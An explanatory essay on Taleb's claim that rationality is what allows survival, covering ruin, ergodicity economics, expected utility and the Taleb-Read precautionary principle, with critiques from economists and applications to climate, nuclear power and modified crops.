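# Taleb's "rationality is what survives" and ruin avoidance in arguments about existential risk from AI

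## Taleb's claim that rationality means survival

In *Skin in the Game* (2018), the essayist and former derivatives trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues that rational behaviour is behaviour that allows survival. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis no longer works when an action could bring a loss from which there is no recovery, even if that loss is very unlikely. Taleb calls such a loss ruin. Examples include a gambler's bankruptcy, a person's death and, at the largest scale, the extinction of humanity. The argument therefore applies to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential, and people who argue about the dangers of advanced AI have taken it up.

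The book is the fifth volume of the *Incerto*, a series that Taleb presents on *Nassim Nicholas Taleb's Home Page* as an investigation of luck, uncertainty and decisions about a world we don't understand. The book's main theme is that people who make decisions should share the harm when those decisions go wrong. A bank director who keeps the pay from the good years and leaves taxpayers with the losses has no skin in the game. Taleb discusses ruin near the end, in a chapter called "The Logic of Risk Taking". In the talk *Skin in the Game* (2019), he told an audience at Google that the chapter should have been its own book, and that anyone who dislikes reading should read only that chapter.

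### A hundred gamblers and one cousin

The chapter's central example is a casino. A hundred people go there for one day, each with a set sum to gamble. Some win, some lose and a few go bust. Someone then counts the money they have left and calculates the average return for a day at the casino. In EconTalk's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb on Rationality, Risk, and Skin in the Game* (2018), a podcast interview, Taleb asked the host, Russ Roberts, whether gambler number 28 suffers if number 27 loses everything. Number 28 is unaffected, and the average is still accurate with number 27 counted as a zero.

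Now suppose one person (a cousin, in the book) goes to the same casino 100 days in a row and plays the same way each day. If the cousin goes bust on day 27, the remaining 73 days of play are lost. An average that includes what the cousin might have won on those days doesn't describe anyone's actual experience.

The average across the hundred gamblers is an ensemble average. The cousin's average daily result over many days is a time average. A quantity is ergodic when the two are equal. They differ here because bankruptcy is an absorbing barrier, a state that a person can enter but never leave. Economists dispute how much ergodicity has to do with rational choice, but readers can understand why the two averages differ without knowing the term.

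The chapter's other example is Russian roulette. Suppose a revolver has one bullet in six chambers, and a player earns a million dollars for each shot survived. The expected value of a shot is the average of the possible results, weighted by probability. With five chances in six of a million dollars and one chance in six of nothing, it is $833,333. Taleb argues that nobody can keep collecting this average. If the player spins the cylinder before every shot, the chance of surviving six shots is about one in three.

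The $833,333 figure has another problem, unrelated to repetition. It counts death as zero dollars, the same as walking away unpaid. If the calculation included any realistic dollar value for a life, even the first shot would look like a terrible bet. The example therefore combines an average that no single player experiences with a death that counts as no loss, and someone could object to how it counts death without having any view on ensemble and time averages. That objection is the one that applies to a one-off gamble with extinction.

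### The definition, and why Taleb judges beliefs by it

Taleb defines rationality in "How to Be Rational About Rationality", the chapter before "The Logic of Risk Taking". The economist Arnold Kling quotes the printed book, with page numbers, in *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*. On page 219 Taleb writes that anything hindering survival "at an individual, collective, tribal, or general level" is irrational, and on page 215 that only actions can be rational, not beliefs. A blog post called *From Taleb* excerpts the online draft of the chapter, which has nearly the same sentence about survival but says "deemed irrational" where the book says irrational "to me". Athenarium's *The intellectual yet idiot* quotes the book's positive form of the definition, that the rational is "that which allows for survival", and also "Rationality is risk management, period."

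Taleb's definition reflects his distrust of models. He argued on EconTalk that calling an action irrational in advance means assuming that one's model includes everything relevant to it, and no model does. For example, preferring one apple today to two tomorrow, which behavioural economists tend to treat as an error, makes sense once the model includes the chance that the person promising the two apples is a fraud or will be dead by tomorrow. Taleb would rather wait and judge a way of acting by its track record.

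Beliefs then matter only through the actions they lead to. Taleb compares them to eyesight, which distorts some things to guide the body better, and concludes that a harmless superstition is not irrational. He had already made this argument about religion with the philosopher Rupert Read, in *Religion, Heuristics, and Intergenerational Risk Management* (Read and Taleb, 2014). They hold that a rule of thumb should be judged by its consequences rather than its truth, and that what matters is whether the populations that hold an idea survive, not whether the idea wins against other ideas. Their main example is debt. Every Abrahamic tradition except Protestantism had some ban on lending at interest, and the ban stopped debts from piling up, whatever reason theologians gave for it. Nobody has recent experience of disasters that come less than once in a generation, but a religious ban can preserve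 the lesson between them.

Missing a real threat can wipe out a population, which is far worse than the small harm done by a false alarm. A population with many silly fears may well outlive one whose beliefs are accurate except that it overlooks a single deadly threat.

A listener called Phil commented on the EconTalk episode that rational belief is belief in proportion to the evidence, and that the "accident of survival" is irrelevant to it. The economists Mervyn King and John Kay, whom Athenarium cites, would keep both ideas and distinguish economic from evolutionary rationality, which seems sensible. A taboo that keeps villagers away from a contaminated well can save their lives even if it rests on a false story about a demon. Taleb doesn't deny this. His remark on the podcast about the stories that religions attach to useful behaviour was "Who cares?" But someone facing a danger that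 nobody has met before has no track record to consult, so the accuracy of their beliefs matters a good deal.

Other listeners pointed out that the same reasoning would once have protected slavery and the burning of witches, which had also been around for a long time. Taleb's claim on the podcast was modest. He said that beliefs that allowed people to survive "cannot be discounted", which is a reason to be careful before abolishing a practice. It doesn't establish that the practice helped anyone, since a custom can persist just because it did too little harm to kill its followers. Read and Taleb themselves also warn that severe risks often don't show up in past data, so a custom that has never led to disaster could still carry such a risk.

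### From one person up to the ecosystem

A definition of rationality as survival needs to specify what is supposed to survive. "The Logic of Risk Taking" does this with a diagram of six layers, where ruin is worse at higher layers. Manifold's review *Po nan Jwèt la* (2018) lists them, from page 229 of the printed book, in ascending order: "you"; family, friends and pets; the tribe; a self-defined extended tribe; humanity; and the ecosystem.

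Part of the reasoning is that each layer contains the smaller ones. When asked for the worst thing that could happen, people first name their own death, but when pressed they agree that it would be worse if their parents, children and cousins died too. The other part is that the layers last for different lengths of time. On EconTalk, Taleb proposed ranking risks by the life expectancy they destroy. In the rough figures from that conversation, a person has perhaps 50 years left and humanity perhaps a billion. A one-in-a-million chance of death then shortens the person's expected life by about 26 minutes, while the same chance of extinction shortens humanity's by a thousand years. Taleb uses this argument to answer critics who say that everybody risks death by crossing the street. He replies that a few thousand crossings hardly shorten a life that was going to end anyway, but that humanity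 should not take comparable risks of extinction.

Taleb added that one can phrase all this in terms of cost and benefit, which is an awkward concession if cost-benefit analysis fails wherever ruin is possible. The 26 minutes and the thousand years are expected values. They support the narrower complaint that ordinary analyses of catastrophic risk leave out most of the cost.

In the book, Taleb also explains the difference by saying that a person is renewable and humanity is not. Children carry on a family and newcomers carry on a tribe, but nothing outside humanity would carry on humanity. A person is renewable only from the viewpoint of a higher layer, such as the family or tribe, and not from their own.

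Taleb's account of courage takes exactly that view. With the philosopher Constantine Sandis, Taleb had been puzzling over how Aristotle could prize both courage, which takes risks, and prudence, which avoids them. Their answer is that someone who swims out to save drowning children shortens one life expectancy and lengthens several others, all of them longer. The act is courageous for the swimmer and prudent for the group. Gambling in a casino or jumping off a cliff protects nobody and earns no such credit. (A commenter objected that Aristotle had no paradox to solve, since he placed courage between cowardice and rashness from the start. That may be right as a point about Aristotle, but it leaves the account of sacrifice standing.)

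The top of the diagram, which places the ecosystem above humanity, is harder to defend. If courage means sacrifice for the layer above, humanity could in principle be obliged to go extinct for the sake of the ecosystem. Manifold rejects the ranking for a related reason, arguing that the ecosystem is neither unique nor irreplaceable. Over 10,000 years, humans and their domestic animals have replaced more than 98% of the biomass of higher mammals, and Manifold holds that protecting the ecosystem matters only insofar as it serves human wishes. The argument about human extinction doesn't depend on settling this disagreement, since both sides place humanity above any person or tribe.

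### Whose survival, and for how long?

The diagram ranks the layers but does not remove conflicts between them, and Taleb's other views imply that such conflicts are normal. Kling quotes the book's claim that the system learns by eliminating people prone to certain mistakes. Fourmilab's review gives the biological version, in which many organisms must die before the species adapts. At Google, Taleb advised twenty-year-olds to start businesses and asked for a high bankruptcy rate in the economy, so the ruin of some founders keeps the economy healthy. The sentence on page 219 makes founding a risky firm irrational because it hinders the founder's survival, but it presumably also makes discouraging such firms irrational because that hinders the economy's survival.

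Taleb had said that what survives is the people who have a religion, not the religion itself. A listener called Eric objected, giving martyrs as his example. Early Christians died rather than affirm Caesar as lord, and in 2015 the Islamic State killed 21 men in Libya who would not renounce Christ. Another listener answered that Eric had the wrong unit, since martyrdom may be good for the Christian "tribe". Read and Taleb, who write of populations, could give the same answer. But that answer makes the definition of rationality looser, because almost anything people do helps something survive if the unit can be chosen after seeing the behaviour.

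Whether a practice counts as rational also depends on the time span considered. A practice might improve the odds of survival over a hundred years and worsen them over a thousand, as a listener called Beck observed, so a verdict based on results would have to wait until the end of time. Taleb has a partial answer in the Lindy effect, named after a New York restaurant where actors noticed that a play that had run for 200 days could expect to run for about 200 more. On this view, a practice's age is already evidence of how long it will last, so nobody has to wait forever. But the evidence is statistical, and Taleb told the Google audience that the effect doesn't hold in every domain.

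### Surviving by luck

Suppose 600 people each play one round of Russian roulette for a million dollars. About 500 survive and collect the money. If surviving made a choice rational, those 500 chose rationally and the rest made the same choice irrationally, which can't be what Taleb means. The obvious fix is to call an action rational when it tends to allow survival. But that tendency is a probability, and someone has to estimate it with a model before the shot, which is what the definition was meant to avoid.

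Taleb's best reply is to look for long records of survival. Someone who has survived a hundred rounds of Russian roulette has either beaten odds of about one in 80 million or been using an unloaded gun, and the unloaded gun is much easier to believe. On EconTalk, Taleb applied this argument to human instincts in general, saying that any statistician would see "some evidence of skills in surviving" in such a record.

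That works when the failures are visible as well as the successes. In an interview with the investors' site MOI Global (2024), Luca Dellanna said that spectators see the ski racers who go flat out and survive, but not the ones who didn't, including Dellanna's cousin. Failed traders can be counted, and Taleb's count, whatever its accuracy, included them. He recalled finding that close to 100% of the finance academics who had taken up trading went bust around the collapse of the fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

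For humanity there are no losers to include, because observers can only find themselves in a world that has survived so far. Whether the yearly chance of extinction has been tiny or large throughout history, anyone alive to look back sees an unbroken run of survival, so the run alone can't show which it was. This weakens the draft chapter's remark that "our survival cannot be that random", though how heavily it should count against the record depends on disputed assumptions about reasoning from one's own existence. Manifold connects the effect to Taleb's absorbing barriers and suggests a way around it. Craters on Earth come only from impacts that left someone to study them, but the asteroids and comets now in the sky aren't filtered this way, so astronomers can use those to estimate the danger instead.

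### A precondition is not a definition

Even if we settled what has to survive, for how long, and what role luck plays, people would still want more than survival. If humanity lasted a billion years under a tyranny it could never overthrow, or in misery that never lifted, it would pass Taleb's test because nothing would have hindered its survival. Under the usual meaning of existential risk, either outcome would be a catastrophe, since humanity would have permanently lost its potential.

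Taleb could answer that ruin means any loss beyond recovery, and that permanent subjection is one. The printed text does equate "what aids survival" with "what avoids ruin", but the two are different. Deciding whether a living but enslaved humanity has suffered ruin requires a view about what was worth keeping, which a criterion of survival alone doesn't provide.

Taleb's most frequent reply is that survival comes before every other aim. He says this of making money and of science: "To do science, you must first survive." On the podcast, he said of survival, "It's not like an option. It's a condition." This is the strongest part of the case, and it explains why an unrecoverable loss differs from a merely large one. After a large loss, people can still pursue what they care about and correct their mistakes.

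But survival can be a precondition for achieving other aims without being what makes a choice rational, just as every car journey needs fuel but having enough fuel doesn't make a journey good. A precondition rules out some options but doesn't rank the rest, so survival gives no reason to choose between two careers that endanger nobody. Nor does it follow that a slightly better chance of survival is worth any sacrifice, and people routinely accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits. Some aims don't require the survival of the person who has them. A swimmer who drowns saving children has still achieved their aim. Taleb can account for this case by considering the survival of the group instead of the individual. But there is hardly anything beyond humanity that its extinction could serve, since nearly everything people value needs somebody to exist, so the precondition argument is most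 convincing when applied to extinction.

At Google, Taleb put the idea in a form that avoids most of these problems: "Take all the risks you want, but make sure you're there tomorrow." This reading makes survival a constraint, so one rules out the options with a serious chance of ruin and chooses among the rest by whatever else one cares about. Someone still has to decide what chance of ruin is acceptable, because the definition gives no figure.

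## Repeated risk, ergodicity and expected utility

Taleb does argue that the acceptable chance of ruin must be very low for anyone who keeps running the risk, and the argument is simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance of ruin in a single exposure. The chance of surviving that exposure is 1 − p, and if the exposures are independent of one another, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin somewhere along the way is whatever remains:

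1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose someone runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin every day. After 100 days the chance of ruin is about 1%, which is easy to ignore. After 10,000 days, a little over 27 years, it is 63%, even though the daily risk never changed.

### When is ruin certain?

Repeating a risk of ruin eventually leads to ruin if the risk p stays the same, because the chance of surviving n periods, (1 − p)^n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is. If the risk changes from one period to the next, the chance of surviving forever is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. This chance is zero if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit, because each factor 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum. But the chance of ruin can't exceed the sum, so a small sum makes survival likely. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every period, the sum is 2% and the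 chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

Ruin can be certain eventually even if the risk falls every year. If the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, which makes eventual ruin certain. But the chance of ruin would take about 10^30 years to reach 50%, which is far longer than anyone needs to plan for. The chance of ruin over a period that people care about is usually more informative than the chance over unlimited time.

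The formula can also mislead when the exposures aren't independent. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a new drug is harmless and a 1% chance that it kills a tenth of its users each year. A user's risk in the first year is 0.1%. With p = 0.1%, the formula gives a long-run certainty of dying from the drug, but the true chance of never dying from it is 99%. Each year without deaths is evidence that the drug is harmless, so the risk for the next year is lower.

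For humanity, the arithmetic of repeated risk is mainly a reason to keep lowering the yearly risk of extinction. It doesn't raise the risk from a single exposure above p. A defender of Taleb could reply that a life or a history contains many risks that each looked like an exception at the time, and that the formula applies to all of them together. That is a good argument against habitually accepting such risks, but it doesn't settle how small a risk must be to be worth taking once.

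### A coin that impoverishes almost everyone and ruins nobody

The argument so far does not require ergodicity, the equality of time average and ensemble average. Taleb's casino example combines that argument with ergodicity, but a coin toss devised by the physicist Ole Peters separates them. Peters, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, recalls on his group's blog, Ergodicity Economics, that he invented the gamble for a 15-minute talk to a lay audience in London in 2011.

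In one coin-flip gamble, a player's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. The average of the two results is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. If players start with $100 and flip 100 times, their average final wealth is about $13,000, but the median player ends with 52 cents and only about 14% finish with more than they started with. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) explains that a few enormous fortunes raise the average.

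The coin is a very clear case of non-ergodicity, but it has no absorbing barrier. Every flip leaves the player with at least 60% of what they had, so wealth never reaches zero. Meder and colleagues write that maximising expected value here leads to "ruin for all players", but they use "ruin" more loosely than Taleb does, since the player with 52 cents can stop, earn money elsewhere and start again.

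A variant in the blog post *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* uses fixed sums instead of percentages, so heads adds $50 and tails takes away $40. This game is ergodic if players can go into debt, since each flip is then worth $5 on average both across players and over time. If they must stop at zero, someone who starts with $100 has a one-in-eight chance of being out after three flips, and more than half of all players eventually go bust even though the game favours them. The barrier also destroys the ergodicity, and the London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* page lists absorbing states as one example of ergodicity breaking. Ruin is one way to make the two averages differ, and the percentage bets in Peters's original coin game are another.

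The remedy for the original coin is to bet less. Suppose the player stakes a fraction f of their wealth each round and keeps the rest aside. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, and the long-run growth rate is

½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

This is largest at f = 0.25. A head and a tail together then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, or about 0.6% growth a round, and the median player turns $100 into $186 over 100 flips. Staking half only breaks even. Choosing the fraction that maximises long-run growth is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. In a 2016 paper, Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann set out the general case for judging gambles by growth over time. Peters has described his "modest contribution" as framing Kelly's result as a question of ergodicity.

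Kelly's remedy works because the player bets only part of their money and keeps the rest after a loss. A civilisation usually can't limit its stake in this way when the gamble risks its own extinction.

### Tyler Cowen's game

In an interview, the economist Tyler Cowen put an all-or-nothing gamble of this kind to the philosopher William MacAskill. A button has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world, and the player may press it repeatedly. Each press multiplies expected happiness by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so n presses multiply it by 1.8^n. The chance that the world survives n presses is 0.9^n. After ten presses, expected happiness has grown more than 350-fold, but the world has probably ended. After 200 presses, expected happiness is about 10^51 times its starting value, and the chance that the world has survived is about one in 1.4 billion.

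Anyone who maximises expected happiness should press every time, which nearly everyone finds absurd. In standard decision theory, however, a rational chooser maximises expected utility rather than expected happiness or money. Utility measures how much a result is worth to the chooser, and it need not rise in proportion to the amount of happiness or money. The example therefore doesn't refute the standard theory, though people who draw on Taleb or Peters sometimes think it does.

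The distinction is three centuries old. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2010) recounts a lottery that Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. It pays $1 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third and so on. Its expected payout is infinite, yet people will rarely pay more than $10 for a ticket. Gabriel Cramer proposed valuing wealth by its square root, and Daniel Bernoulli by its logarithm, so that an extra dollar means less to someone who is already rich.

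Applied to one press of Cowen's button, with present happiness set at 1 and extinction at 0, such functions disagree:

| Utility of happiness x | Not pressing | Pressing once | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 1 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | press |
| √x | 1 | 0.9 × 1.41 = 1.27 | press |
| tenth root of x | 1 | 0.9 × 1.07 = 0.96 | refuse |
| ln x | 0 | 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × (−∞) = −∞ | refuse |

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone with logarithmic utility refuses any chance of extinction, whatever the prize. Expected utility can therefore represent aversion to ruin. This doesn't require an infinite penalty, since someone whose utility is the tenth root of happiness assigns extinction a utility of zero and still refuses to press. If utility has an upper limit, someone may accept the risk at first and refuse it later. Someone who values happiness at x/(1 + x) presses twice, is indifferent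 about the third press and refuses the fourth, because by then the possible gain in utility is too small to justify the risk of losing what they have.

The infinite penalty also fails when every available option carries even a tiny chance of extinction, because all the options then score minus infinity and the chooser can't rank them. Any function that implies refusing Cowen's button also has a moral drawback. If happiness counts for less as there is more of it, then saving a life is worth less in a large, happy world than in a small one. Many utilitarians reject that and consider the linear row of the table correct. Theorems about averages can't settle their disagreement with common sense over Cowen's game, because it is about ethics.

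### What economists object to

Peters thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of utility function. Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, point out that an expected value is an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen. The average is meaningful to a person if many people actually pool their results, or if that person's own results will approach it over time. Otherwise, they argue, nobody ever experiences it. They propose that people choose whatever makes their wealth grow fastest over the long run, and they call the resulting programme ergodicity economics.

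The point about pooling is a strong one for existential risk, because there are no other humanities with which to share the losses.

The argument is much weaker as a refutation of expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern axioms in 1944, showing that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The proof doesn't assume ergodicity, or that anyone will repeat a gamble. Peters and Adamou's slogan that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility" is true of a player with linear utility who keeps flipping the coin, in the sense that this player will almost certainly end up poorer. But the player may know that and still prefer a small chance of a vast fortune. Preferring the option that almost certainly comes out ahead in the end is also a matter of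 taste, though a reasonable one, especially for someone investing over decades.

In a 2020 reply in *Nature Physics*, the economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang tested the growth rule by comparing a process that shrinks $10,000 to half a cent over three rounds with one that gives a 99.9% chance of $10 million and a 0.1% chance of nothing. By their reading, the rule favours the half-cent, because its growth rate is very low but finite, while any chance of hitting zero makes the other's average growth rate minus infinity. Growth rates are therefore least helpful when ruin is possible, which is the case that concerns Taleb. If the risk is repeated, a gambler who faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin every round and one who faces a 1-in-2 chance both reach zero eventually, so their long-run growth rates are equally bad, although the first can expect to last thousands of times longer.

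Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares ergodicity economics with expected utility theory on a standard problem, how much of one's savings to hold in shares. If shares return μ on average with volatility σ, and a safe asset returns r, maximising growth means holding (μ − r)/σ² of one's wealth in shares. Expected utility, with the functions economists most often use, gives the same expression divided by γ, which measures the investor's aversion to risk. The answers agree only when γ is 1, which is logarithmic utility. If shares return six percentage points more than the safe asset with a volatility of 20%, every growth maximiser should borrow to hold 150% of their wealth in shares, while an expected utility maximiser with a γ of 3 should hold 50%. Toda also doubts that ergodicity economics can help with slightly more complex problems, such as how much to spend and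 invest at each stage of life.

Peters and Adamou answer the charge that their theory is just logarithmic utility under another name. They look for a transformation of wealth whose changes are ergodic. If gains and losses are fixed sums, the transformation is wealth itself. If they are percentages, it is the logarithm, and other dynamics require other functions. Someone who uses the matching function as their utility will make the same choices under either theory. On this account, time averages explain why a person would have a particular utility function, whereas the standard theory takes the function as given. This always attracted Peters, who finds psychological explanations "hard to constrain and circular", according to *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021).

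### Testing the idea on people

It also predicts that the same person should be neutral about risk when gambling for fixed sums, and as cautious as logarithmic utility implies when gambling for percentages. Meder and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen with 18 people, who each received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) at the start of two separate days. Participants watched how each of nine abstract images changed their wealth, by fixed amounts of up to 428 kroner on one day and by factors from roughly a half to two on the other. They then made 312 choices a day between gambles, each consisting of two images with a 50% chance of getting either one. At the end of each day, the experimenters paid out ten of the chosen gambles, picked at random. Participants behaved as though their utility was roughly linear on the additive day and roughly logarithmic on the multiplicative one.

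Critics replied that the sample was small and that the two days differed in other ways, including how much wealth participants could expect to reach and how clearly they could foresee the results. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and 58 people. This time participants saw their wealth change after each of 160 choices in each condition. The researchers had planned to stop once one model was ten times better supported than the other, and the ergodicity model reached that threshold. The replication wasn't independent, because Peters co-wrote the paper with Oliver Hulme, who had worked on the original experiment, and others. In Brussels, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*,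 found a similar shift only among people who had to decide quickly.

These results make it hard to maintain that ergodicity economics makes no testable predictions, which was Toda's main reason for calling it pseudoscience. They do less to undermine expected utility. The model that did worse in Copenhagen assumes that people apply one fixed function to each gamble separately. Someone who cares about their final payout would also consider the rounds still to come, and might well choose differently in the two games without any change in what they want. The multiplicative gambles also included no possibility of ruin, since the worst image in the 2026 experiment left participants with 43% of their wealth. Evidence of how people gamble also doesn't settle how they should gamble.

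### One bet or many?

A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, applied these ideas to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. It combined Peters's averages with Taleb's claim that ruin rules out cost-benefit analysis. It would keep expected value for gambles that are one-off or have fixed stakes, and use ergodicity economics when stakes multiply and the gamble repeats. Longtermists could then continue to value every life equally and still refuse to keep pressing Cowen's button. In a simulation of 500 worlds that were each to press it 200 times, the last one ended after round 59. This roughly matches the expected number of worlds surviving 59 rounds, 500 × 0.9^59, which is almost exactly 1.

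One objection in the comments was that this is an argument only against risk neutrality, meaning linear utility. A truly risk-neutral person would say that a large enough prize in a rare surviving world makes up for the 500 dead worlds. Someone who can't accept that isn't risk neutral, and expected utility theory can already represent their preferences.

Matt Ford, an economics researcher at St John's College, Oxford, objected that repeated gambles can't be separated from single ones. Two flips of Peters's coin are the same as one bet with a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. The proposal would treat this bet differently depending on whether it was described as two flips or as one bet. Likewise, pressing Cowen's button 200 times is a terrible gamble whether it is described as 200 bets or as one bet with a one-in-1.4-billion chance of a wonderful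 world and otherwise no world at all.

Peters once questioned whether single gambles exist. In the 2010 paper, he wrote that any decision belongs to a history, and he asked of the supposedly isolated case, "Does the individual making the decision die immediately after the event?" He meant the question to sound absurd, and it does for most financial decisions, but in a gamble on extinction the answer may be yes.

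## The precautionary principle for collective ruin

Four years before *Skin in the Game*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) proposed a rule for gambles of this kind in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. It is a version of the precautionary principle, which requires people who propose an action suspected of severe public harm to show first that it is safe. Governments have endorsed milder versions since the 1980s. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 2014 paper's rule covers far fewer actions than these versions but is much stricter about those it covers.

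To apply the precautionary principle, a regulator asks whether the harm from an action could spread through the whole system, whether it would be irreversible, and whether it has fat tails, meaning that one extreme event can outweigh all the others combined. If all three answers are yes, whoever proposes the action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. Until then, nobody may take it, whatever its benefits. In all other cases, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough.

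A new virus can spread wherever people go, unlike a car crash, which doesn't cause crashes in other cities. Taleb and his coauthors think scientists can often study how the parts of a system are connected to tell whether harm could spread, even if nobody can predict what will go wrong. Connections also tend to produce fat tails, because shocks that would have averaged out start to reinforce each other. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion together, whereas nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so human weight has thin tails. Financial firms had become much more dependent on one another before the crash of 2008, but data from two calm decades didn't show how far a failure could spread.

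The paper summarises the policy in four quadrants:

| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the system |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, but calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle |

The table leaves out irreversibility. Pandemics and financial crises belong in its bottom-right corner, yet humanity has recovered from all of them so far. Elsewhere, the paper reserves the precautionary principle for "total irreversible ruin", such as the extinction of humans or of all life, so anyone who used the table alone would invoke the principle much too often.

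They also do not quantify "near-certainty". The University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, a summary of Read's position, sets a stricter standard. If some alternative carries no risk of ruin, the proposer must show that the risk of ruin from their proposal is zero. No experiment can show that a risk is exactly zero, so this standard amounts to a ban whenever such an alternative exists.

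### Why doubt calls for more caution

Taleb and his co-authors argue that doubts about climate models are a reason for governments to act now, although people who have those doubts often conclude that governments should wait for better models. Suppose a model predicts 3 degrees of warming, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 degree, and suppose 7 degrees would be ruinous. The chance of ruin is then about 1 in 30,000. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees instead, the chance is about 1 in 44. The extra uncertainty also makes very mild warming more likely, but mild warming in one possible future does not prevent ruin in another. Read argues on these grounds, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, that climate sceptics should want stronger action than people who trust the models.

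This assumes that doubt widens the forecast without moving its centre. Someone with reason to think the models overestimate warming will expect less than they predict, which could well lower the chance of ruin. The change may also be too small to matter when tails are thin. In the paper's illustration, the chance of ruin rises from 10^−40 to 10^−30, which is ten billion times higher but still negligible.

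### Nuclear power and modified crops

The authors test the rule on two technologies that environmental campaigners have often opposed together. They leave nuclear power mostly outside it. A reactor accident can be terrible for the region around it, but scientists have studied the dangers extensively and the harm from local use falls far short of global. Decisions about small amounts of nuclear power can therefore rest on careful cost-benefit analysis. In large quantities, the authors would worry about unseen risks and invoke the principle. They leave the boundary between small and large to further analysis. (Taleb disclosed a payment for lecturing to a nuclear industry association in 2011.)

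Taleb and his co-authors argue that genetically modified crops fall "squarely" under the precautionary principle. The plants can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then remove the new genes from the wild. The crops also reach nearly everyone's diet. In 2014, almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified, and corn goes into many processed foods. Farmers have altered plants by selective breeding for millennia, but Taleb and his co-authors think this is safer because changes start locally and harmful ones die out before they spread. An engineered crop can cover a large share of the world's farmland within a few years, without that long trial.

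The argument about diet is weak. "The Precautionary Principle" exempts vaccines for lack of systemic risk, although billions of people have received them, so wide exposure can't be enough to bring a product under the rule. The ecological argument is better, since plants reproduce and most vaccines don't. But a gene can spread irreversibly without ruining anything, and the paper doesn't explain how a modified corn plant could cause the biosphere to collapse. Taleb and his coauthors would reply that demanding such an explanation puts the burden of proof back on the people who urge caution.

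Two years later, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). It found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale posed different risks to human health than conventionally bred ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. The committee acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

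By 2016, farmers had grown modified crops commercially for about 20 years without a catastrophe. Taleb and Read are right that a record of this length is very weak evidence about rare disasters, so by itself it should do little to reassure someone who accepts the rule. Even if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 14%, there would be a 5% chance of getting through 20 years unharmed. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

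But biologists know more than the length of the record. They know what the added genes do and which wild plants a crop can cross with. This knowledge bears on whether global harm is possible, which is the first question in the paper's procedure. The paper dismisses such expertise with a comparison to roulette, where one asks a probabilist, not a carpenter, about the odds of going broke. That works because everybody already knows what a roulette wheel can do. The carpenter's knowledge would be useful if someone suspected that the wheel was warped.

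### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) had argued a decade earlier, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, that a strong precautionary principle is useless because it forbids everything, including doing nothing. Banning genetically modified crops could block "golden rice", which is engineered to supply vitamin A and might save lives. Banning nuclear power could mean burning more coal. Slow testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, often out of a mistaken belief that nature is benign.

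Sunstein was criticizing a principle that applies to any possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Most of these examples don't count against the narrower rule, because delaying a medicine can kill many people but can't end humanity. Taleb and his co-authors argue that hunger doesn't count against it either. They compare accepting genetically modified crops to avoid famine with playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and point to safer remedies, such as ordinary vitamin supplements and burning less American corn as fuel.

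They also add to Taleb's reply about crossing the street: pedestrians look before they cross, and one person's fatal mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. Read adds that staying at home forever would be incautious, because a person who never exercises becomes ill, and that people must judge what is cautious "on balance". Judging this way is sensible, but it comes close to the weighing of risks that the principle was meant to replace.

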